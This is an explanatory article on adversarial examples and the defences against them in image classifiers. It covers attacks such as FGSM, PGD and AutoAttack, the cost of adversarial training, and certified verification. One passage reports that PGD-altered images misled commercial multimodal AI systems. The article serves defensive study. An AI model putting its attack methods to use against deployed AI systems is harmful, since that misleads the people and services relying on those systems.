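# Adversarial training and certified robustness for neural networks: what they cost, what they cover and why few deploy them

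## What are adversarial training and certified robustness meant to protect against?

Adversarial training and certified robustness are the two main ways of making a neural network resist inputs that somebody has altered to fool it. Most research on them concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard research collection. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each number in one such photograph by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labels the original a panda and the altered copy a gibbon, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes.

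The altered copy is an *adversarial example*, an input changed on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Random noise of the same size would rarely do this. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number in a picture by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the total. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker moves every number by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the total, each change adds only 0.00007, but together they add about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.03. Real networks are more complex, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is enough to make them vulnerable. The same altered picture also tends to fool other networks with different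 designs and training data, so an attacker can often prepare it without access to the target.

### What the attacker may do

A defence has to assume some limits on the attacker, who could otherwise replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. Researchers call the statement of these limits a *threat model*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as a malware filter classifying a malicious file as safe. Researchers usually assume the worst case for knowledge, a "white-box" attacker who knows the network and the defence completely. Security engineers have long held that a system should stay safe even when its design is public, and Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to neural networks.

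An attacker's capabilities are usually defined by how far the altered input may be from the original. Here, a picture's colour values are scaled from 0–255 to 0–1. The *ℓ∞ ball* of size ε around a picture contains every picture in which no value differs from the original by more than ε. The *ℓ2 ball* contains every picture whose Euclidean distance from the original, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is at most ε. In both cases ε is the attacker's *budget*.

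*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, adopted the budgets that have become usual. The ℓ∞ budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. At 8/255, a colour value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, is 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to move one value by about 127 steps out of 255, sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other forbids, so a result for one does not carry over to the other.

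Researchers chose these budgets to be small enough that the correct label should stay the same throughout the ball, not to realistically model attackers, who can also rotate an image or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues defend the ℓp setting as a minimum, arguing that a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

### Three kinds of accuracy

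*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. *Certified accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly and for which someone has also proved that no change within the ball alters the answer. Take ten made-up test images:

| Images | Answer on the unaltered image | Answer under attack | Proof of stability | Counts towards |
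|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | found | clean, robust and certified accuracy |
| 5–6 | right | right | not found | clean and robust accuracy |
| 7–9 | right | wrong | impossible | clean accuracy |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | found, for the wrong label | nothing |

Clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy 60% and certified accuracy 40%. Images 5 and 6 account for the difference between the last two figures. Both the attack and the proof failed on them, so a better attack might succeed or a better proof might go through. The true share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change is therefore between 40% and 60%. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size; Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, an attack gives an upper bound on true robustness and a certificate gives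 a lower bound, often a very loose one. Image 10 shows that a prediction can be provably stable and still wrong.

### Why weak attacks flatter a defence

Since an attack only gives an upper bound, a poor attack gives a number that is too high. The best-known cheap attack is the one Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). Training software can already compute the gradient of a network's loss, its measure of error, with respect to every value in the input. The gradient tells the attacker whether raising a given value makes the error larger or smaller. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

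x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The attack needs only one gradient computation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the attack's inventors designed it to be fast, not optimal. The gradient gives the slope only at the starting point, so if the loss curves inside the ball, one large step can miss the point where the loss is highest. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) instead takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the picture back into the ball whenever it leaves.

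In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked one of their defended CIFAR-10 networks in several ways at a budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten points.

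Training against a weak attack raises the same problem in a worse form. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples of handwritten digits, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large budgets, networks trained this way are not robust to PGD at all. The networks had learned to handle only the narrow set of pictures that FGSM produces.

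### Defences that only hid the gradient

A defence can also defeat a strong attack without making the network any safer. FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient, so a network whose gradient is zero, random or misleading will stop them even when there are many adversarial examples nearby. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of a few levels before classifying the picture. Most tiny changes to a colour value don't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, the attack has no direction to move in, and measured robust accuracy rises sharply. An attacker who knows about the rounding can bypass it quite easily by running the picture through the complete defence, then computing the gradient as though the rounding step passed its input along unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough for the attack to work.

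Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed this trick and others, such as averaging the gradient over many random draws when a defence relies on randomness. They tested these attacks on nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted for 2018. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, and four of the seven, when used on their own, fell to zero accuracy. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not depend on hidden gradients and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

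Athalye and colleagues also listed results that should make a reader suspicious. These include a one-step attack beating a many-step one, and an attacker who cannot see inside the network doing better than one who can. They also include an attack failing when there is no limit on the size of the change, since such an attack should always succeed unless it is broken.

An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a new defence reported one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them without new techniques, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. The defences' inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without reworking it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues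 concluded that adaptive attacks always need tailoring by hand.

### A common yardstick

Tailoring an attack to a defence takes expert time, and few defences were tested that way. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that anyone could run without tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different measure of error. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that flips the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using the gradient, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed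 it as the minimum test for any new defence, which is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' view that no automatic test can be conclusive.

RobustBench publicly ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To keep this standard test meaningful, its organisers admit only classifiers that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. The test can still greatly overestimate robustness, as it did for an early entry called k-winners-take-all. This defence keeps the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the input change which signals survive and make the gradient useless. Its inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack thirty times instead of once reduced it to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when its gradient-free attack does noticeably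 better than the others, and RobustBench accepts results from outside attackers who beat the standard score.

The leaderboard reports only upper bounds, so it doesn't include certificates. It also lists no undefended models for comparison, a gap that *VanillaBench* (2026) set out to fill. The leaderboard is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and "robust accuracy" in recent papers usually means accuracy under AutoAttack.

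### Robust without proof, and proof without robustness

Even a strong attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Adversarial training attacks the training inputs during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. The network learns to resist the worst inputs that this attack can find, but the ball may contain worse ones. The evidence for the method is therefore empirical. Researchers have tested it with strong attacks for years, and a good part of the measured robustness has survived.

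A *certified defence* returns a prediction along with a proof that the prediction stays the same for every input within a stated ball. Some methods compute limits on how much the network's outputs can change when the input moves within the ball. *Randomised smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Other methods build the network so that its *Lipschitz constant*, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, stays below a known value.

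*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) argues that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no workable way to prove it. A linear classifier may be easy to fool but is trivial to certify, because the distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer flips is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. If the score is 0.02 and the length is 1, the answer provably holds for every change of ℓ2 length below 0.02, but that guarantee is nearly worthless against an attacker who can make changes of length up to 0.5. Applying a proof method to an existing network likewise does not make the network harder to fool. A useful certified defence must be both robust and provably so, which usually means training the network with the proof in mind.

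### A decade of work and little use

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, searched ten years of preprints and found just over 10,000 papers that seemed to concern adversarial examples, 1,652 of which seemed to be about defences. From these they picked 211 distinct defence papers with public code, and got the code of 46 running. They also count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Despite this work, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call reliable robustness inside an ℓp ball an open problem.

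Adversarial attacks still work. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used plain PGD, a technique from about 2017, against freely available image models. The altered pictures also misled commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With pixel changes of at most 8 steps out of 255, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% depending on the system and the task. The systems did show some resistance: when the changes were limited to half that size, attempts to make them mistake one person for another almost always failed.

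Adversarial training and certified defences both resist such changes to a measurable degree, yet few deployed systems use either. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the methods themselves: adversarial training scales poorly to large models and lowers clean accuracy, while randomised smoothing is slow and typically certifies robustness only to changes too small to see. They also concede that attackers have often had easier options, such as putting a sticker on a real object, and that critics could reasonably ask why imperceptible changes mattered at all. If slow computation and lost accuracy are the main obstacles, reducing them would bring the methods into wider use, but it would change little if the methods guard against the wrong attacks.

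## How does adversarial training work, and how much computing does it need?

Adversarial training differs from ordinary training only in that an attack alters the training pictures before each update of the network's weights. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to picture x, S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, and E is the average over all pictures x and their labels y. The attacker solves the inner maximisation to find the most damaging change, while the defender solves the outer minimisation to find weights θ for which even that change does little harm. If the inner maximum is small enough for a picture, no allowed change can fool the network on it. In practice, training uses the worst change that an attack, usually PGD, can find.

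### One training step

PGD repeats the following update, in which α is the step size and Π moves the change back into the allowed set:

δ ← Π_S( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)) )

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each colour value move by up to 8 out of 255 and took seven steps of size 2. If a colour value in a training picture is 120, the attack's random starting point in the ball might set it to 123. The network classifies the picture, the gradient shows that raising the value would increase the loss, and the value goes up to 125. Two more steps in the same direction would take it to 129, outside the ball, so the projection returns it to 128. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, and each reverses direction if its gradient changes sign.

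After the seventh step, the software computes the loss on the attacked picture using its original label, then updates the weights as in ordinary training. It processes a batch of pictures at once, often 128. It then discards the attacked versions, because the updated network will have different weak points.

This update treats the attacked pictures as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which picture is the worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that a step that lowers the loss at the worst point also lowers the maximum loss. Neural networks are not quite smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

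### How close PGD comes to the worst case

The method makes sense only if PGD rarely misses much worse pictures nearby. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test pictures from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the loss at these points was nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on the gradient of the loss would do much better than PGD.

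Their evidence can't rule out a rare and much worse picture that gradient methods almost never find. PGD also misses some adversarial pictures that stronger attacks find. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a small network against PGD. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.2% under fifty steps of PGD and 50.5% under AutoAttack. This 3.7-point difference is much smaller than the gap between FGSM and PGD can be.

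### Larger networks and the first results

A robust classifier has to separate whole balls of slightly altered pictures, one around each original, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the originals alone and therefore a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks which could learn to read digits under ordinary training gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD. With larger networks, the loss on attacked pictures fell. For CIFAR-10, they made the layers of a standard network ten times wider.

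On MNIST, the researchers allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.3 on a 0–1 scale. An ordinary network was right on 99.2% of clean digits but only 6.4% of digits altered with FGSM. The adversarially trained network was right on 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% of digits altered by their strongest attack, which ran 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD was 45.8%, which they called far from satisfactory. Attacks made without access to that network were less effective. It was right on 64.2% of pictures prepared against a separately trained copy and 86.0% of those prepared against an ordinary network.

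### Counting the passes

Counting passes through the network gives an estimate of how much computing adversarial training needs. A forward pass, from picture to answer, counts as one unit. A backward pass computes gradients in two parts of about one unit each, one for the input and one for the weights. Ordinary training needs the forward pass and both parts, or three units. An attack step doesn't change the weights, so it needs only the forward pass and the input gradient, or two units. A training iteration with K attack steps therefore needs 2K + 3 units.

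| Attack steps | Units per iteration | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1× |
| 1 | 5 | 1.7× |
| 7 | 17 | 5.7× |
| 10 | 23 | 7.7× |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count 27 units for ten steps, nine times the computation of ordinary training. The extra four units come from the TRADES loss, a variant of the objective that compares the network's answers on the clean and attacked versions of each picture, so the network has to process both.

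Measured times are in the same range. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 with two graphics processors (GPUs). Ordinary training took 1.2 hours, training with one attack step took 2.9 hours, and training with seven steps took 9.1 hours. These ratios are somewhat higher than the count predicts, presumably because the count includes only the work of passing pictures through the network.

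### Free and single-step training

Most of the computing in adversarial training goes into the attack, so most attempts to save computing target the attack. The backward pass of ordinary training can also produce the input gradient with almost no extra computation. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) used each backward pass to update both the weights and the attack. They put each batch through the network several times in a row, so that every picture received several attack steps, and divided the number of epochs (passes through the whole training set) by the number of repeats. They reported robustness comparable to PGD training on CIFAR-10, with training 7 to 30 times as fast as other strong methods. They also trained an ImageNet classifier in two days on four GPUs, and it kept 40% accuracy under PGD.

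Wong, Rice and Kolter pointed out in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that "free" adversarial training still took over ten hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training can take minutes. They went back to FGSM, which takes a single step, but started that step at a random point in the ball instead of at the original picture. The resulting networks resisted PGD about as well as networks trained against it.

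### Why single-step training can collapse

Single-step training sometimes fails suddenly, which researchers call *catastrophic overfitting*. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and in three runs the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, and between two of these snapshots, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network still resisted FGSM, so the training software showed nothing wrong.

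FGSM's single step finds a damaging picture only if the loss rises fairly steadily along the way. Training rewards the network for making that step harmless, which can happen in two ways. The network can become safe throughout the ball, or its loss can bend so that the slope at the start points in a useless direction. The second is another case of a hidden gradient, this time produced by accident during training. FGSM then no longer makes adversarial examples, and the network is in effect training on clean pictures, which is why clean accuracy goes up.

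Pan's measurements fit this account. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00 across the collapse. The decline began only 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, so a check once per epoch would have missed it. A three-step PGD test would have been badly misleading, because accuracy under it rose to 86% while ten steps broke the network.

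Further training doesn't repair the damage either. Pan tested mixtures of the collapsed weights and a running average of the weights, which was still robust. From the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Reducing the loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards their robust values.

The random start has limited benefits. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that it works by making the average change smaller, so that a straight line approximates the loss better, and showed that it fails at larger budgets. Jia and colleagues found in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) that it only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Later methods draw the starting noise from a wider range,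 as N-FGSM does, or penalise the network when its gradient changes direction between nearby points, as GradAlign does. De Palma, Durand and colleagues showed in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) that certified training can also prevent the collapse, even when the goal is only to resist attacks, not to prove robustness.

### What the shortcuts save

Comparing these methods is hard when every paper uses its own network, data and schedule. Pan and Yao trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods, three times each, for 100 epochs and with no outside data. A selection of their results:

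| Training method | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 7,027 s |
| Multi-step PGD without averaging | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| Free training | 44.3% | 1,979 s |
| FGSM | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 s |

LIET, a single-step method from 2025 that removes information about the correct label during training, came within half a point of the best multi-step result and took 37% as long to train. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, it slightly beat multi-step PGD (19.9% against 19.8%) and took 40% as long. GradAlign took longer there than the multi-step training it was meant to replace. Plain FGSM's score of 37.3% is as high as it is because the benchmark keeps the version of the network that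 did best on held-out pictures, usually one from before the collapse.

The averages also conceal large differences between runs. FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over its three runs, and for another method, ELLE, it was 25 points. *SORA* (2026) argues that many fast methods require a lot of hidden tuning, often because users have to work around this kind of instability. A method that is three times faster saves no computing if it has to be run three times to produce a usable network.

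Pan proposes checking robustness after every epoch and resetting the weights to their running average if robustness has dropped by more than eight points. Added to a single-step method that collapsed in two of four runs, the reset prevented every collapse and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. A run took about an hour, compared with two for multi-step PGD. But Pan calculates that zero collapses in only four runs is consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53% with the reset. The reset also doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM, because there the running average loses its robustness too.

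### Fine-tuning a finished network

Another way to reduce the computing needed is to take a network that has already been trained and make it robust. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) used a vision transformer, a common type of image network, with 85 million weights. After ordinary training, it classified 96% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but none under attack. They ran one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then froze the rest. Updating 3.6% of the weights gave a robust accuracy of 41.6%, compared with 41.2% for updating all of them. On two other transformers, their method fell two to three points short of full training.

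The saving was almost entirely in memory, which fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB. Forty epochs took 4.84 hours instead of 4.86. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, took 7.1 hours and reached only 38.6%. Freezing weights saves so little time because the weight gradients account for only one of the 23 units of computation in an iteration with ten attack steps, so leaving them out would save about 4%.

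*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) saves further computing by running PGD on only the most informative pictures in each batch. It reports robustness comparable to full PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with computing reduced roughly in proportion to the number of pictures attacked. By the count above, attacking half of each batch would reduce a ten-step iteration from 23 units to 13. For classifiers built on language models, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cuts the operations per step by 29.6% by computing the attack on a stripped-down copy of the model, with a moderate loss of robustness.

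### Robust overfitting and generated pictures

All of these methods reduce the computing needed for training, but none gets far past 50% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. One obstacle is *robust overfitting*. During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps rising, while accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks and then declines. Robust overfitting develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting and also affects training against strong attacks. The network memorises how to handle the attacked versions of its training pictures, and much of what it memorises doesn't carry over to new ones. When Goodwin and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the most robust version appeared after 6.4 of 9.1 hours in one run and after 1.3 of 3.0 hours in another.

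The usual remedies are to keep the version of the model that does best on held-out images and to average the weights over recent training. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, averaging raised the score of multi-step PGD from 44.3% to 50.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that updating only a few weights has a similar effect, which would explain how their method could beat full training on one network.

A more direct remedy is more data. A robust classifier has to learn the right answer for every point in a ball around each picture, which seems to take many more examples than ordinary classification. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and a network trained for 100 epochs sees each one 100 times. Researchers use image generators to produce millions of new pictures in the same ten classes, so the network sees most pictures only once or twice and has little chance to memorise them. Bartoldson and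 colleagues found that generators that made better pictures gave a lower loss for the same amount of computing. One of their networks, trained on generated pictures alone, still reached 71.7%, more than the previous record.

Pan and Yao banned generated pictures from their benchmark because using hundreds of millions of them blurs the line between training and test data, which may make robustness look better than it is. Some of the gains may come from training pictures that closely resemble the test set, though this objection doesn't show that the gains are false.

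### How far more computing can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing alone would solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. The pictures came from seven generator settings of different quality, and the whole study took more than 230 training runs. They then fitted a formula for the loss on a mixture of clean and attacked test pictures. For generated pictures of perfect quality, it reads:

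L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. The fitted exponents are small (α = 0.24 and β = 0.23), so halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures. The computing needed grows with the product of N and D, so halving both terms takes roughly 370 times as much.

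The formula also showed that earlier record-holding networks were too large for the amount of data used to train them. One had 267 million weights and a robust accuracy of 70.7%. With the same computing budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights that reached 71.6%. Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million pictures (300 million of them distinct), about a hundred times as many as each run in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Training took over 10²¹ operations, and the network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, almost three points above the previous record.

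No later entry on RobustBench appears to have beaten this. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 98 networks on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget, none published after 2024.

For perfect generated pictures, E is 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy by fitting a straight line to their results, which gave accuracy as about 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to 89.8% accuracy, so the formula predicts that even an infinitely large network with unlimited data would level off near 90%. They also put human accuracy on the same attacked pictures at about 90%, and estimated that a network would need around 10³⁰ operations to match it, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

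That estimate extends a curve to hundreds of millions of times more computing than the largest training run used to fit it, so the exact figure is not very reliable. It also assumes today's training methods, and a better algorithm would follow a different curve. Still, with current methods, each further point of robustness seems to take far more computing than the last. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress has to come from better algorithms and network designs.

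### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their label

A ceiling of 90% makes sense if some attacked pictures no longer show what their labels say. AutoAttack had fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the attacked versions of these to three members of their own research group and to GPT-4, an AI model that can describe images. The three people got about 64% right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. If the people had got all the other test pictures right, their accuracy on the whole set would have been 90.5%.

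This is the source of the claim that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their label, but the claim is a little too strong. The 10% is the average human error, and people also mislabelled some of the unaltered originals, which are only 32 pixels wide. Bartoldson and colleagues also applied a stricter test, counting a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like a different object, and most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

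Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%. So invalid pictures in the benchmark explain part of the network's shortfall from a perfect score, but people still do much better than the network. The study is small, and its participants knew CIFAR-10 well. Its pictures also came from attacks on one unusually robust network, and earlier research had found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

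The finding also affects training, because the ten-step attack used there can spoil pictures in the same way. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that the training attack has made look about as much like a dog as a horse, yet the network is still trained to label it "horse".

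## How can a network be proved robust by bounding its outputs, and what does the proof cost?

Adversarial training leaves open whether the ball contains an adversarial example that the attack missed. A verifier tries to rule this out by working with the network's scores. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. The *margin* is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so the answer is right as long as the margin is positive. The network is robust on a picture x with label y if the margin is positive everywhere in the ball:

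min_{x′ ∈ ball} min_{i ≠ y} [ f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) ] > 0

Here f_i is the score of class i. The ball contains too many pictures to check one by one, so a verifier must either find the minimum exactly or calculate a number that the margin cannot fall below. If this lower bound is positive, the proof is complete, but if it is negative, the network may still be robust because the bound may be too loose.

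### Why exact answers are hard

Most networks in this research use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the sign of every ReLU's input were known, the network would reduce to a linear function and the minimum would be easy to find. But 30 ReLUs whose inputs could be positive or negative allow over a billion combinations, and real networks have thousands of ReLUs.

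Probably no method can solve the problem quickly in every case. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit Katz and colleagues (2017) and Sälzer and Lange (2021) with proving that it is NP-complete. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take exponential time in the worst case.

A fast exact verifier could also quickly solve every logic puzzle of the following kind, which nobody knows how to do. The puzzle has statements a, b, c and so on, each true or false, and conditions such as "a or b or not c". Each statement becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), so the allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around 0.5. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. The term a − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between.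 The margin is the sum of these terms over all conditions and all statements. It is positive everywhere in the ball exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so an exact verifier would determine whether a solution exists.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to get a lower bound is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with a range. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the margin is

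0.1 + h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x)

The two neurons always cancel, so the true margin is 0.1 for every x. IBP puts both h₁ and h₂ in the range [0.4, 0.6]. It then combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, although no single input produces both, and gets a lower bound of 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.1 on the margin. Because this bound is negative, IBP can't certify the network at this point, even though the network is robust there.

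In a full network, IBP stores each range as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the weights with their minus signs removed. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range. Because |W| has no negative entries, uncertainties only add up and never cancel. In the example, the final weights are 1 and −1, so the two radii of 0.1 add up to 0.2 around a centre of 0.1.

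### Linear bounds and splitting into cases

A *linear relaxation* tracks how each neuron depends on the input. In the example, x is always positive, so both neurons equal x, the margin is 0.1 + x − x, and the bound is exactly 0.1.

This gets harder when a ReLU's input can have either sign. Let x range from −0.2 to 0.2 instead. The ReLU now has a kink inside the range, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line is 0.5x + 0.1, and the lower line can be αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. Using the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂ gives

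margin ≥ 0.1 + αx − (0.5x + 0.1) = (α − 0.5)x

With α = 0, the lower bound is −0.1, no better than IBP's. With α = 0.5, it rises to 0, still just short of a proof.

*Branch-and-bound* completes the proof by splitting the problem into cases. If x is negative, both neurons output 0 and the margin is 0.1. If x is zero or positive, both output x and the margin is again 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so the point is certified.

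The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps. CROWN is a method for passing linear bounds through a network, α stands for the adjustable slopes, and β stands for extra variables that account for the conditions defining each case. The verifier keeps splitting cases until every case has a positive bound, it finds an adversarial example, or time runs out. Each split can double the number of cases, so the number can still grow exponentially.

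How much branch-and-bound helps depends on the network and the budget. Kaulen and colleagues list published results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with MTL-IBP (explained below). At a budget of 2/255, CROWN alone certified 51.4% of test pictures and branch-and-bound certified 63.2%. For a network trained for 8/255, the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%.

The added time can be very large. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change their comparison of the best networks.

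### Why the network has to be trained for the proof

Even with these tools, adversarially trained networks are usually impossible to certify at useful budgets. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran branch-and-bound on such networks for up to 600 seconds per picture. At 2/255, one CIFAR-10 network withstood AutoAttack on 73.3% of test pictures, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500 it tried. At 8/255, the figures were 41.6% and zero. The verifier certified more pictures, 17.4%, for a TinyImageNet network, perhaps because the budget was only 1/255 and training had strongly penalised large weights.

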